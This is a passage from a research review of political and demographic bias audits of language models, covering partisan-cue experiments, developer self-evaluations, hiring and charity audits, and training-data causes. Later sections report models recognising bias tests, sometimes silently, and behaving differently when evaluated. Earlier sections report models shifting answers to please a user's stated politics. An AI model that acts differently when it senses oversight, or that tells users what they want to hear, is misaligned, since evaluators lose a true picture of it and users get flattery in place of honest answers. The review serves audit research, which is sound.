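The main measure is the share of questions on which a model's answers are closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. For the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested, it was 57 to 63 percent over all the questions and 75 to 82 percent on the 293 that divide the parties most. This share is easier to interpret than a compass score because it refers to real people, but it is coarse. Changing an answer from "favour" to "oppose" is only one step on the scale, but it switches the party to which the model is counted as closer on that question. A model that answers like a typical Democrat could also get the same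 figure as one far to the left of the party.

Outside the United States, parliamentary votes can serve the same purpose. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They removed the preambles, which often argue for the motion, and asked each model to vote for or against what remained. Political scientists have already rated most of the parties in these parliaments on economic and social scales. The researchers worked out how the parties' votes relate to those ratings, then applied the same relation to the models' votes to place models and parties on one map.

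In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing and far-right parties, such as the PVV in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain. Two models built for Norwegian and Spanish followed the same pattern. But the models look more moderate on the map than in the agreement figures. In the Netherlands, they scored about 4 to 6 on economic issues and about 5 to 6 on social issues, where the progressive Dutch parties score 1 to 2. The researchers' summary of the models as liberal and progressive fits Norway better than the Netherlands.

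Voting records cover far more topics than a quiz, and nobody picked the motions to test ideology. But parties also vote tactically, for instance because they are in government. A model that approves almost everything would resemble whichever parties do the same, whatever the motions contain. The models in this study were also small or old, with GPT-4o mini among the newest, so the results are a weak guide to current systems.

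In a paired test from the same study, the researchers added a party's name to the request as the motion's sponsor and counted how often the model's vote changed. Most models supported an identical motion less often when it supposedly came from a right-wing party. The effect was especially clear in Llama 3 8B and the two GPT models, though Llama 2 7B became more supportive with most sponsors. A party's name can therefore reduce a model's support for a proposal even when the text is the same. This is a disparity in how models judge political actors, separate from any lean on the issues.

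### Requests from opposite sides

People usually ask a chatbot to explain, argue or write something, rather than to vote on motions, and they may do so from either side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of such requests, made by combining 150 topics with nine kinds of task. A pair might consist of a request to argue for the Democrats' health policy and a request to argue for the Republicans'. A grading model then judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count as uneven.

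The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. A high score means that supporters of both sides would get similar help, but a model that served both sides equally badly could also score well. When the answers were uneven, the score doesn't show which side got less help. The two requests in a pair also ask for different content, so a gap could come from the user's apparent politics or from the position the model is asked to defend.

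Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score every answer, including the model's own. GPT-5's scores agreed with Claude's on 92 percent of a sample of pairs, and two rival models scored slightly higher than Claude, so the ranking doesn't look like plain favouritism. But the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which had recently gained a passage on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic reports that such instructions can noticeably change the results, so small differences between the top models mean little.

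OpenAI also graded its own models, and it tested no others. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, scored every answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
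- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The scores have no natural unit, and even the reference answers OpenAI wrote didn't score zero. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show political bias. That estimate covers all answers, including recipes and spreadsheet formulas, so we can infer little from it about answers to political questions.

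OpenAI found that its own models showed little bias when answering neutral or mildly slanted questions, and more when answering charged ones. The models somewhat accommodated the slant of the question, and charged liberal questions pulled their answers further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did.

### Thirty questions, thirty words

A *Washington Post* test from June 2026 found a much starker lean. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. The newspaper put political questions from an academic study to six models and told them to answer in no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level. A reporter then sorted each answer by whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

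The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of each model's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments: 80 percent for GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Gab's Arya, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gab markets Arya as a model with conservative principles. The percentages fit a set of 30 questions, which would mean GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on 24 of them and only right-leaning arguments on one.

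OpenAI told the newspaper that it could not replicate the findings. A critic who reran the experiment on two of the models replicated them only under the same conditions. The table shows the percentage of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| Rerun with the same instructions | similar | 38.0 |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
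| Without any of the instructions | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8 | 0 |

Thirty words leave little room for a second point of view. The other instructions also had an effect, possibly because of a harmless-looking request not to give "the essay" a title. Essays usually argue for something, so the word "essay" may have encouraged one-sided answers, though the differences between wordings were within the margin of error.

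The last row depends on which questions count as political. One question in the original set was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The test counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would probably reject it. The critic kept only questions for which at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That left 95 answers per model, and GPT-5.5 gave only the left's arguments in 15 of them.

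GPT-5.5 can still lean despite the lower figure, because an answer can mention both sides and favour one. Under a stricter scoring of the same 95 answers, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's showed at least some preference for the left's position, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's, though most of these preferences were mild. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this scoring, with spot checks by the critic, so it has the same weakness as the developers' own tests. Overall, it seems that GPT-5.5 usually presents both sides when it has space, but leans towards the centre-left more often than not.

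### Grok in four tests

Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but audits disagree about where it stands. In Schaul's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave purely left-leaning ones more often. In Anthropic's test, Grok 4 treated requests from the two sides almost equally. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that they had changed little as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the one noticeable exception.

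A fourth test, *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), placed Grok slightly on the right. It put eight models through 20 role-played scenarios, such as a dispute over surveillance cameras in the model's supposed neighbourhood. Each scenario had four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three judge models rated how strongly the answers expressed ten values, five that the researchers class as liberal and five as conservative. A weighted sum of the ratings gave a score from −100 on the right to +100 on the left.

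Seven models scored between 25 and 39, all clearly on the left. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.81, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that chance could explain the difference from zero. The paper also gives Grok's score as −22.7 in one place and −17.84 in another, without explaining the discrepancy.

The judges also gave a score of +15.5, rather than zero, to an answer written to be balanced. The other models therefore lean less to the left than their scores suggest, and Grok leans more to the right. The scale counts "moral certainty" as conservative and "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal, so a model can move to the right just by sounding sure of itself. These two values account for about a third of the distance between Grok and Claude in the published table of values. Grok and Claude were also two of the three judges, though all three agreed closely.

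These results are compatible because they come from different versions of Grok and measure different things. A model can help both sides equally when asked, favour the left's arguments in a 30-word answer, and sound like a stubborn individualist in a role play.

Grok may also have a lean that someone introduced on purpose. It presented only the right-leaning position on transgender rights, which The Decoder notes matches Musk's public stance. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention, but one topic is weak evidence for that. Even if the suspicion is right, Grok would have an open lean on one subject, shown to every user, rather than a trigger that depends on who is asking.

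### When the asker is a conservative Republican

All of these tests leave the user's identity unstated or imply it through the request. Törnberg and Schimmel stated it outright and kept the question the same. In April 2026, they tested six models from five developers: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers first asked each model 1,643 questions from the Pew survey, the Political Compass Test and a shorter Pew quiz, without any introduction. They then picked the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, added the two quizzes, and asked these again under six conditions. In one condition, the question stood alone. In two others, it followed the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" instead. In the remaining three, the asker was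 a university researcher auditing AI models, a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress, or one at the conservative Heritage Foundation. The two phases produced 30,990 responses.

The six models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 questions when the user gave no introduction. When the user was introduced as a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 points, to between 14 and 43 percent. It fell furthest for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to 14 or 15 percent. On the Political Compass statements, five models moved from left to right of centre, and GPT-4o stayed on the left.

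For a progressive Democrat, the share rose by 10 to 17 points, to between 85 and 93 percent. The average distance to Republicans shrank by 0.081 under the conservative cue, while the average distance to Democrats shrank by 0.010 under the progressive cue. Törnberg and Schimmel summarise this difference as a ratio, which is about 8.0 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

That ratio is less reliable than it looks because its denominator is close to zero. The researchers later repeated the main conditions three more times. The table shows how far each model's answers moved toward or away from Democrats, with positive numbers meaning away.

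| Model | Conservative cue, average of four runs | Progressive cue, first run | Progressive cue, average of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.086 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.099 | −0.019 | −0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.114 | −0.016 | −0.015 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.146 | −0.002 | −0.008 |
| GPT-5 | +0.228 | −0.010 | +0.008 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.229 | −0.005 | +0.018 |
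| Average | +0.150 | −0.010 | 0.000 |

The conservative cue's effect hardly changed with repetition, but the progressive cue's effect vanished on average, so no meaningful ratio can be calculated. Measured in shares of questions, and using the midpoint of each range, the conservative cue had a little over three times the effect of the progressive one.

### The ceiling

Part of the asymmetry comes from the starting point. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 75 percent of questions can rise by at most 25 points but can fall by 75. Taking the middle of each range again, the progressive cue moved the model about 58 percent of the way to the top of the scale, and the conservative cue moved it about 61 percent of the way to the bottom. Measured this way, the two cues are about equally strong. This calculation is rough because no real model would reach 0 or 100 percent, but the conclusion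 clearly depends on whether shifts are measured in points or as a share of the available distance.

The distance measure also has a ceiling. In the invented example, a model that answers "favour" is as close to Democrats as a single answer can get. If a progressive cue moves it to "strongly favour", its distance to Democrats grows from 0.25 to 0.32, even though it has moved left. Some accommodation to progressives may therefore count as no change or even a move to the right. This could be why GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 have positive values in the last column.

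Törnberg and Schimmel discuss the ceiling and use it to argue against another explanation, that post-training has taught models to resist conservative cues. Under that explanation, the models that lean furthest left should shift least when the asker is conservative. They shifted most, with a correlation of 0.80 between a model's initial lean and its shift. But a model that starts further left must shift more to reach the same end point, which would produce such a correlation by itself. With only six models, the 95 percent confidence interval also runs from about zero to 0.98.

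A left-leaning starting point would also reconcile these results with OpenAI's, which seem to show the opposite asymmetry. OpenAI measured departures from an objective answer. If a model starts slightly to the left, a charged liberal question pushes it further from the middle, while a charged conservative one first pulls it towards the middle. Törnberg and Schimmel measured movement from wherever the model started, so in their results a conservative cue can produce a larger shift.

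### Whom the models take the asker to be

Törnberg and Schimmel propose that a model's default political lean is itself an accommodation to a likely asker. A bare multiple-choice question about politics looks like part of a survey, and most surveys come from researchers. If the model's training data associate academics with left-wing views, the model may be giving the answer an academic would expect, even when nobody has said who is asking.

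To test this, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on each of the 30 most divisive questions. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the Democratic option 75 percent of the time. This rose to 87 percent when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat and fell to 19 percent for a conservative Republican. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker, and 94 percent of 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar. Introducing the asker as an academic auditor changed the share of Democratic answers by no more than 5 points in any model, as one would expect if the models already assumed the asker was an academic.

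These findings fit the proposal, but each has another explanation. A model that treats the Democratic option as correct may also report that a neutral asker wants to hear it. The academic introduction may have made no difference because it carries no political information. The models also rated the unnamed asker's politics on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and the average was 3.9, almost exactly in the middle.

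The researchers' follow-up also counts against the proposal as a full explanation of the lean. They introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student with civics homework, or a retiree with a mailed survey. If the default answers catered to a left-leaning academic, the retiree should have received noticeably different ones. On the 30 questions, the retiree and ordinary American introductions moved the answers away from Democrats by about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican introduction. The student introduction made no difference. A small part of the measured lean may depend on the imagined auditor, but most of it remains for people with no stated politics. Törnberg and Schimmel say they have not shown that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone could write one.

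Alternatively, the models may have taken the cue as an instruction. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker, but a model could read it as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes. The think-tank introductions are better evidence of accommodation, because "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation" is hardly a request to adopt a role. They produced the same asymmetry, though it was smaller.

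### A large change that nobody alleges was planted

A few words about the user's politics at the start of a prompt are enough to cause a change of 28 to 62 points, far larger than the racial gaps of up to about 15 points in the hiring audits. GPT-5 reacts in almost the same way as DeepSeek-R1, and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta do so to a lesser degree. Someone who saw only the DeepSeek-R1 results might well suspect a hidden trigger, but nobody alleges that these five competing companies all planted the same one for Republicans. Törnberg and Schimmel point to post-training as the cause, since human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

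The pattern of change also fits accommodation better than a backdoor. Answers shift more as the political cue gets stronger, from the think-tank researcher to the declared partisan, and they give users more of what they presumably want. A saboteur who wanted to harm a political group would aim for answers that look normal but serve the group worse.

A model may adjust its opinions to the asker's politics without changing the quality of its work. In a related experiment, Debevc and colleagues told the models themselves to adopt political roles. The roles moved some models across most of the political compass but had only a modest effect on how the same models judged whether messages were hate speech. If a model wrote worse code for conservatives, the shifts in its survey answers would not predict or explain that.

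## How the design of an audit changes the gap it finds

Audits of the same model sometimes reach opposite conclusions about which group it favours. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women's names when Nghiem and colleagues asked them to choose among job candidates, but gave women lower salaries when setting pay for one candidate at a time. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) attributes such contradictions largely to the design of the audits. An *instrument effect* is a change in a measured disparity caused by how the audit's questions are posed. Showing two dialects side by side had such an effect, and so did limiting political answers to 30 words.

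In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's findings about charity extend to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and included several checks that most audits lack.

### Opposite results in a charity test

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and combined them with names that signal race and gender to make 600 appeals. Fourteen models handled the appeals in three formats: rating the priority of a single appeal from 1 to 5, ranking several appeals, and dividing $10,000 among several people.

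The table compares each group with White claimants. Positive numbers favour the minority group, and the brackets contain 95 percent intervals.

| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | no detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

Only Asian claimants have a clear advantage in one format and a clear disadvantage in the other. For Black claimants, the advantage disappears but does not reverse. The effects are also small. A loss of 0.067 positions amounts to dropping one place in about one of every fifteen rankings.

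When models divided money, the racial gap was larger when the comparison was less obvious. In a *transparent* prompt, all the appeals were identical except for the names. In a *disguised* prompt, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the stories so that each appeared equally often with every group. Most models split the money equally in nearly every transparent prompt about race, and the average racial gap was $36. In disguised prompts, equal splits almost disappeared and the gap rose to $121. The cause of a person's hardship still mattered more than race. People who had lost a job or suffered an accident received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused the problem.

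Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate disparities. That may be right, but some of the increase from $36 to $121 could be noise. The dollar figures average the absolute gap in each model, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel. Chance can add to the gap when a model gives unequal amounts, but not when it splits the money equally.

### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

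Vohra and Ravikiran combined each of 12 invented résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients with the 40 names from the charity test. They tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two openly available ones (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). Each model rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about single profiles, and ranked sets of four. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in the rankings. They reasoned that if a model had to rank identical applications, its ranking would be arbitrary and mostly reflect the order of the list.

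The study compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's, in each combination of the three fields and three formats. None of the gaps in these 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names (interval from 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's figure and in the same direction. The models recommended 56 percent of applicants for interview overall, and recommended those with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names (interval from 0.5 less to 0.2 more). In the disguised rankings, the models placed Black names 0.03 positions ahead, but the interval ran from 0.15 behind to 0.20 ahead.

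Before collecting any data, the researchers chose to test mainly whether the hiring gap between Black and White names reverses between rating and ranking. The gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They acknowledge that this interval could contain a reversal as large as the published one.

### What the new results refute

The main test was not well matched to the charity results. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, so finding none in hiring doesn't contradict him. The reversal was clear only for Asian claimants. For Asian applicants in hiring, the difference between formats was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24, which is too wide to show whether the reversal also occurs in hiring.

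Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that the rule against ties may explain part of the original reversal. Other figures make this unlikely to be the main explanation. In Lukk's disguised prompts about race, models broke the rule and gave tied ranks only 0.06 percent of the time, which suggests they would seldom have given ties even if allowed. Yet the penalty for Asian claimants was larger in these prompts (0.075 positions) than in the transparent ones (0.050).

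Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their own five models on the original charity appeals. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than White ones, and Black claimants got ratings 0.193 points higher. Both results have the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero. Vohra and Ravikiran conjecture that something about the charity appeals may produce the reversal, but their study can't identify what. It does show that a format effect found in charity cannot be assumed to exist in hiring.

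### Checking that an audit could find a gap

An audit may find no disparity because the model is fair or because the audit is too insensitive to detect one. *Minimal But Conditional (2026)*, an audit of résumé screening, notes that researchers rarely confirm that their method can detect bias at all. Vohra and Ravikiran used four safeguards against missed bias and false alarms.

A placebo arm repeats the audit without the cue. The researchers filled some disguised rankings with four names of the same race and gender, assigned the names to meaningless groups, and compared those groups. Any gap between these groups must come from chance or a flaw in the design, so a real racial gap should be clearly larger. The paper doesn't report the size of the placebo gap, so readers can't make this comparison.

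As a control, the researchers planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The sizes appear to be in standard deviations.

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero, so the audit could not have distinguished those disparities from none. The clearest racial gaps in the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues were only about 0.06 to 0.07 standard deviations, so a ranking test of this precision would probably miss them. Planted controls test only the analysis and the amount of data. They don't show whether the models associated the names with race, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not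 measure.

**Equivalence bounds.** A gap may exist even when the result is not significant. An equivalence test can limit how large that gap could be. The researcher sets a margin in advance and calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap, which corresponds to a 5 percent test on each side. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the researcher can rule out a gap as large as the margin.

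For ratings in hiring, the margin was Lukk's 0.090 points. The standard error was 0.023, so the interval is

0.047 ± 1.645 × 0.023, or about 0.009 to 0.084.

The true rating advantage is therefore probably below 0.090 points. The two studies are still consistent, because Lukk's interval begins at 0.05 and chance could explain the difference between the estimates.

For hiring rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions, but the original data were far too imprecise to test it because they could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.25 positions or more. After seeing this result, Vohra and Ravikiran collected 600 more rankings from each model. They disclose this addition and report it separately from the planned comparisons. With all the data, the gap was 0.008 positions and the bound was 0.052.

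That bound rules out less than it seems to. It comes from comparing Black with White names, while the margin comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. In lending and triage, the rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions respectively, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either field.

To correct for many comparisons, the researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold. With 36 comparisons, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 36, or about 0.0014, for the smallest p-value, about 0.0028 for the second smallest, and so on. The largest p-value at or below its threshold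 counts as significant, along with every smaller one.

The rating advantage for Black names in lending was 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which implies a p-value of roughly 0.002. That would easily pass an ordinary significance test but narrowly fails the corrected one. The advantage in hiring was almost the same size. Two similar results make a small, real rating advantage plausible, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge, so the fact that no difference survived correction does not mean that all were zero.

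### First on the list

Candidate order also affected the rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate in a disguised list gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could therefore produce an apparent racial gap larger than Lukk's penalty for Asian claimants. Both studies prevented this by rotating the order so that each group appeared equally often in each place.

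The position effect was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049. But the interval for the difference between them includes zero, so it isn't clear that position matters more. The researchers also reported the position effect without correcting it for multiple comparisons.

Other studies support the basic finding. In the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, most models tended to prefer the first candidate when the outcome was favourable. *Overwhelmed by Choice (2026)* reports that models' choices moved towards the start of a list as the list grew, even when the correct answers were spread evenly. This shift mostly followed the order of the options, not their index numbers.

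The labels given to candidates can still affect the result. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models (2026)* describes a model trained to find the right résumé among fifteen. It did well when that résumé came first, largely because the first résumé always had the label "A". An auditor who rotates the candidates but not their labels would need to check the effects of both position and label.

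### Uneven applications and missing context

Vohra and Ravikiran almost reported a large wording effect that did not exist. They repeated part of the hiring audit with two paraphrases of the instructions. With one of them, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White names, although they had scored slightly higher with the original wording.

The cause was the researchers' assignment of names, which in this smaller test happened to put Black names on weak applications more often. Even with the original wording, the applications with Black names would have averaged 2.96 points and those with White names 3.39. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to −0.01. They then redistributed the names evenly and again found no effect. A paired audit is designed to prevent this mistake, but analysing only a subset of the data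 can reintroduce it.

The paraphrases changed only a few words, and neither version named an employer or described a workplace. Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps with prompts like these, but much larger ones after they added details about a real company. The hiring result is therefore good evidence about plain prompts but little evidence about a deployed system that supplies such details.

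Whether a model reasons or explains itself may also affect the gap. Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning off where they could, but when they turned it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. They regard this test as exploratory. By contrast, *Small Changes, Big Impact (2026)* reports that asking 18 models to give a rationale slightly increased average disparities between groups, from 0.065 to 0.072 when models compared candidates directly. Both results can be right, because reasoning before a decision is a different task from justifying one.

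### When a model recognises the test

A model may treat people more equally in an obvious test of bias than in ordinary use. To check whether models could recognise the tests, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed each model a request it had received, and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five possible purposes, including a test of fairness, and another let the models answer in their own words. The table gives the share of rankings that models identified as fairness or bias tests, and the share in which they tied all four candidates.

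| Candidates in the ranking | Multiple choice | Own words | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, different races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Same profile, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different profiles, different races | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Different profiles, same race and gender (placebo) | 74% | 5% | 0% |

The multiple-choice question exaggerates how often models recognise an audit. The placebo rankings compared no demographic groups, yet models called 74 percent of them fairness tests when the question offered that answer. The unprompted answers are more informative, although they were classified by a simple keyword rule that nobody checked independently. They suggest that models usually recognise a transparent audit but rarely a disguised one. In these answers, models never described a single-profile request as a fairness test, which is some reassurance about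 audits that show one applicant at a time.

A transparent audit may understate a disparity, because a model that recognises the test and ties every candidate will show no gap, whatever it does elsewhere. But the ties don't prove that the models have a hidden preference. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, and ranking identical applications equally is sensible when ties are allowed.

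Lukk argued that equal splitting was specific to race and gender because models seldom did it when appeals differed in the cause of need. But the cause of need is a reason to give people different amounts. A hobby is a better comparison because it gives no such reason, and the hobby results suggest that irrelevant differences in general lead to equal treatment. The models recognised the hobby comparisons as fairness tests just as often, so Vohra and Ravikiran could not tell whether the models split equally because the difference was irrelevant or because they recognised a test.

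Research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, has grown quickly. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated that work with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, some of them from discrimination tests. The researchers measured the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing. Results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did best.

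GPT-5.4's answers again depended on the question. For two sets of tests, it almost never said the motive was to measure performance, but usually said the same transcripts came from a benchmark. Li and colleagues also point out that asking a model directly gives an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted.

Models can notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* reports that the internal states of all six models studied differ between test prompts and ordinary ones. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 5, one of the five models in the hiring audit, says that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The company's June 2026 report on Mythos 5 adds that its models do not always say when they notice a test. The 2 percent recognition rate for disguised rankings is therefore a lower limit.

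It is harder to establish how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Value Leakage (2026)* examined answers that models slant towards their own values. Adding a sentence that told the models each prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the slant in almost every model. The researchers infer that the models had probably not been treating the original prompts as tests, because if they had, the added sentence would have changed nothing. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported signs of evaluation awareness that seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour.

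A prompt that resembles a test can change results even if the model has no notion of being tested. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six openly available models to complete text about people with traits such as baldness or long hair. Some versions of the prompts mentioned gender or contained explicit instructions. On average, these changes moved about half of the probability between pronouns, generally away from "he" and towards "they". Similar changes to two published bias tests altered the results and sometimes reversed them.

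The question itself may cause part of this shift, because asking for a "gendered pronoun" is not the same as asking for any word. Gao and Kreiss also caution against inferring awareness. Training data contain many bias tests, and a model could simply have learned which answers usually follow such text.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by examining a model's internals. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) altered how strongly a model represented concepts such as a protected trait and observed whether the model's decisions changed. The decisions depended substantially on such traits even where ordinary audits suggested little or no bias. This method shows what a model's decisions can depend on, but not how large a gap real applicants would face.

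### What an audit needs to report

Vohra and Ravikiran concede that names are a weak signal of race and also convey class, that 12 profiles per field is a small sample, and that five models cannot represent all models. Their profiles were synthetic and public, and the results apply to short prompts. Their figures are still useful as a baseline, but only for audits that use similar models, profiles and prompts.

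Before anyone uses an audit's gap in this way, the audit should report:

- the exact prompt, the answer format, the model version and settings, and whether the model could give ties
- how it rotated the candidates, and whether each group appeared on equally strong applications
- the gap in a placebo arm, in the same units as the main result
- the smallest planted disparity that it reliably recovered
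- every comparison it made, with intervals before and after any correction
- an upper bound on any gap that it describes as absent
- whether models recognised the test, and how the researchers asked them

Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings support a baseline gap of at most about 0.084 points between Black and White names on a five-point scale, for the five models they tested with plain prompts. Their triage test, which used rankings, could have failed to detect a gap of more than twice that number, measured in rank positions. An auditor who finds a larger gap in another format would need to test ordinary models in that format before calling the gap unusual.

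## How disparities arise without a plan

An audit can measure a gap without showing where in training it came from. A few developers publish their training text, filters and intermediate model versions, and researchers have used these to trace some disparities to a stage of training. For many others, including the reversal in the résumé audits, explanations are still conjecture.

### What filters remove from the training text

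A model that learns to predict text also learns which words tend to occur together, such as "nurse" and "she". *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Thaler et al., 2026) traced links between gender and occupation from Dolma, a public text collection, into OLMo, a model trained on it. The base model's output expressed these links more strongly than the text did. This can happen because a model that favours the most likely word turns a 60–40 split in its training text into a more lopsided one. Fine-tuning on example answers partly evened out how women and men were represented but left the occupational stereotypes in place.

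The training text can also contain too little of a dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public pretraining collections for African American English (AAE). They found it in 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in the general collections, and in 0.0009 percent of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text.

These figures come from a classifier developed on tweets, and it makes many mistakes. Three native speakers of AAE checked a sample of the documents it had flagged in C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents. They found features of AAE in 45 percent of the texts the classifier was least sure about, and in only 23 percent of those it was surest about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The true share in C4 may therefore be lower still, unless the classifier also missed many AAE texts. The annotators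 thought that about half of the texts with AAE features were probably not written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

The makers of C4 removed documents containing any word on a fixed block list. By Deas and colleagues' counts, this cut the whole collection from 395 million to 365 million documents, or by about 8 percent, but cut the documents classified as African American English (AAE) from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37 percent. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters that score a text's language, quality or toxicity, and 13 were more likely to keep mainstream English than AAE.

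Hofmann and colleagues found dialect prejudice in T5, which Google trained on C4, and in other models. But Deas and colleagues did not train a model with and without C4's filters, so their study doesn't show how much filtering adds to the prejudice. The scarcity of African American English in training data also can't easily explain why models associate the dialect with laziness. That association depends more on the content of the remaining texts and who wrote them.

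### How a slight preference grows

In post-training, people can't judge every answer a model gives. Developers therefore often train a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. In a common version of this method, the ideal end point of training is

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference ÷ β)

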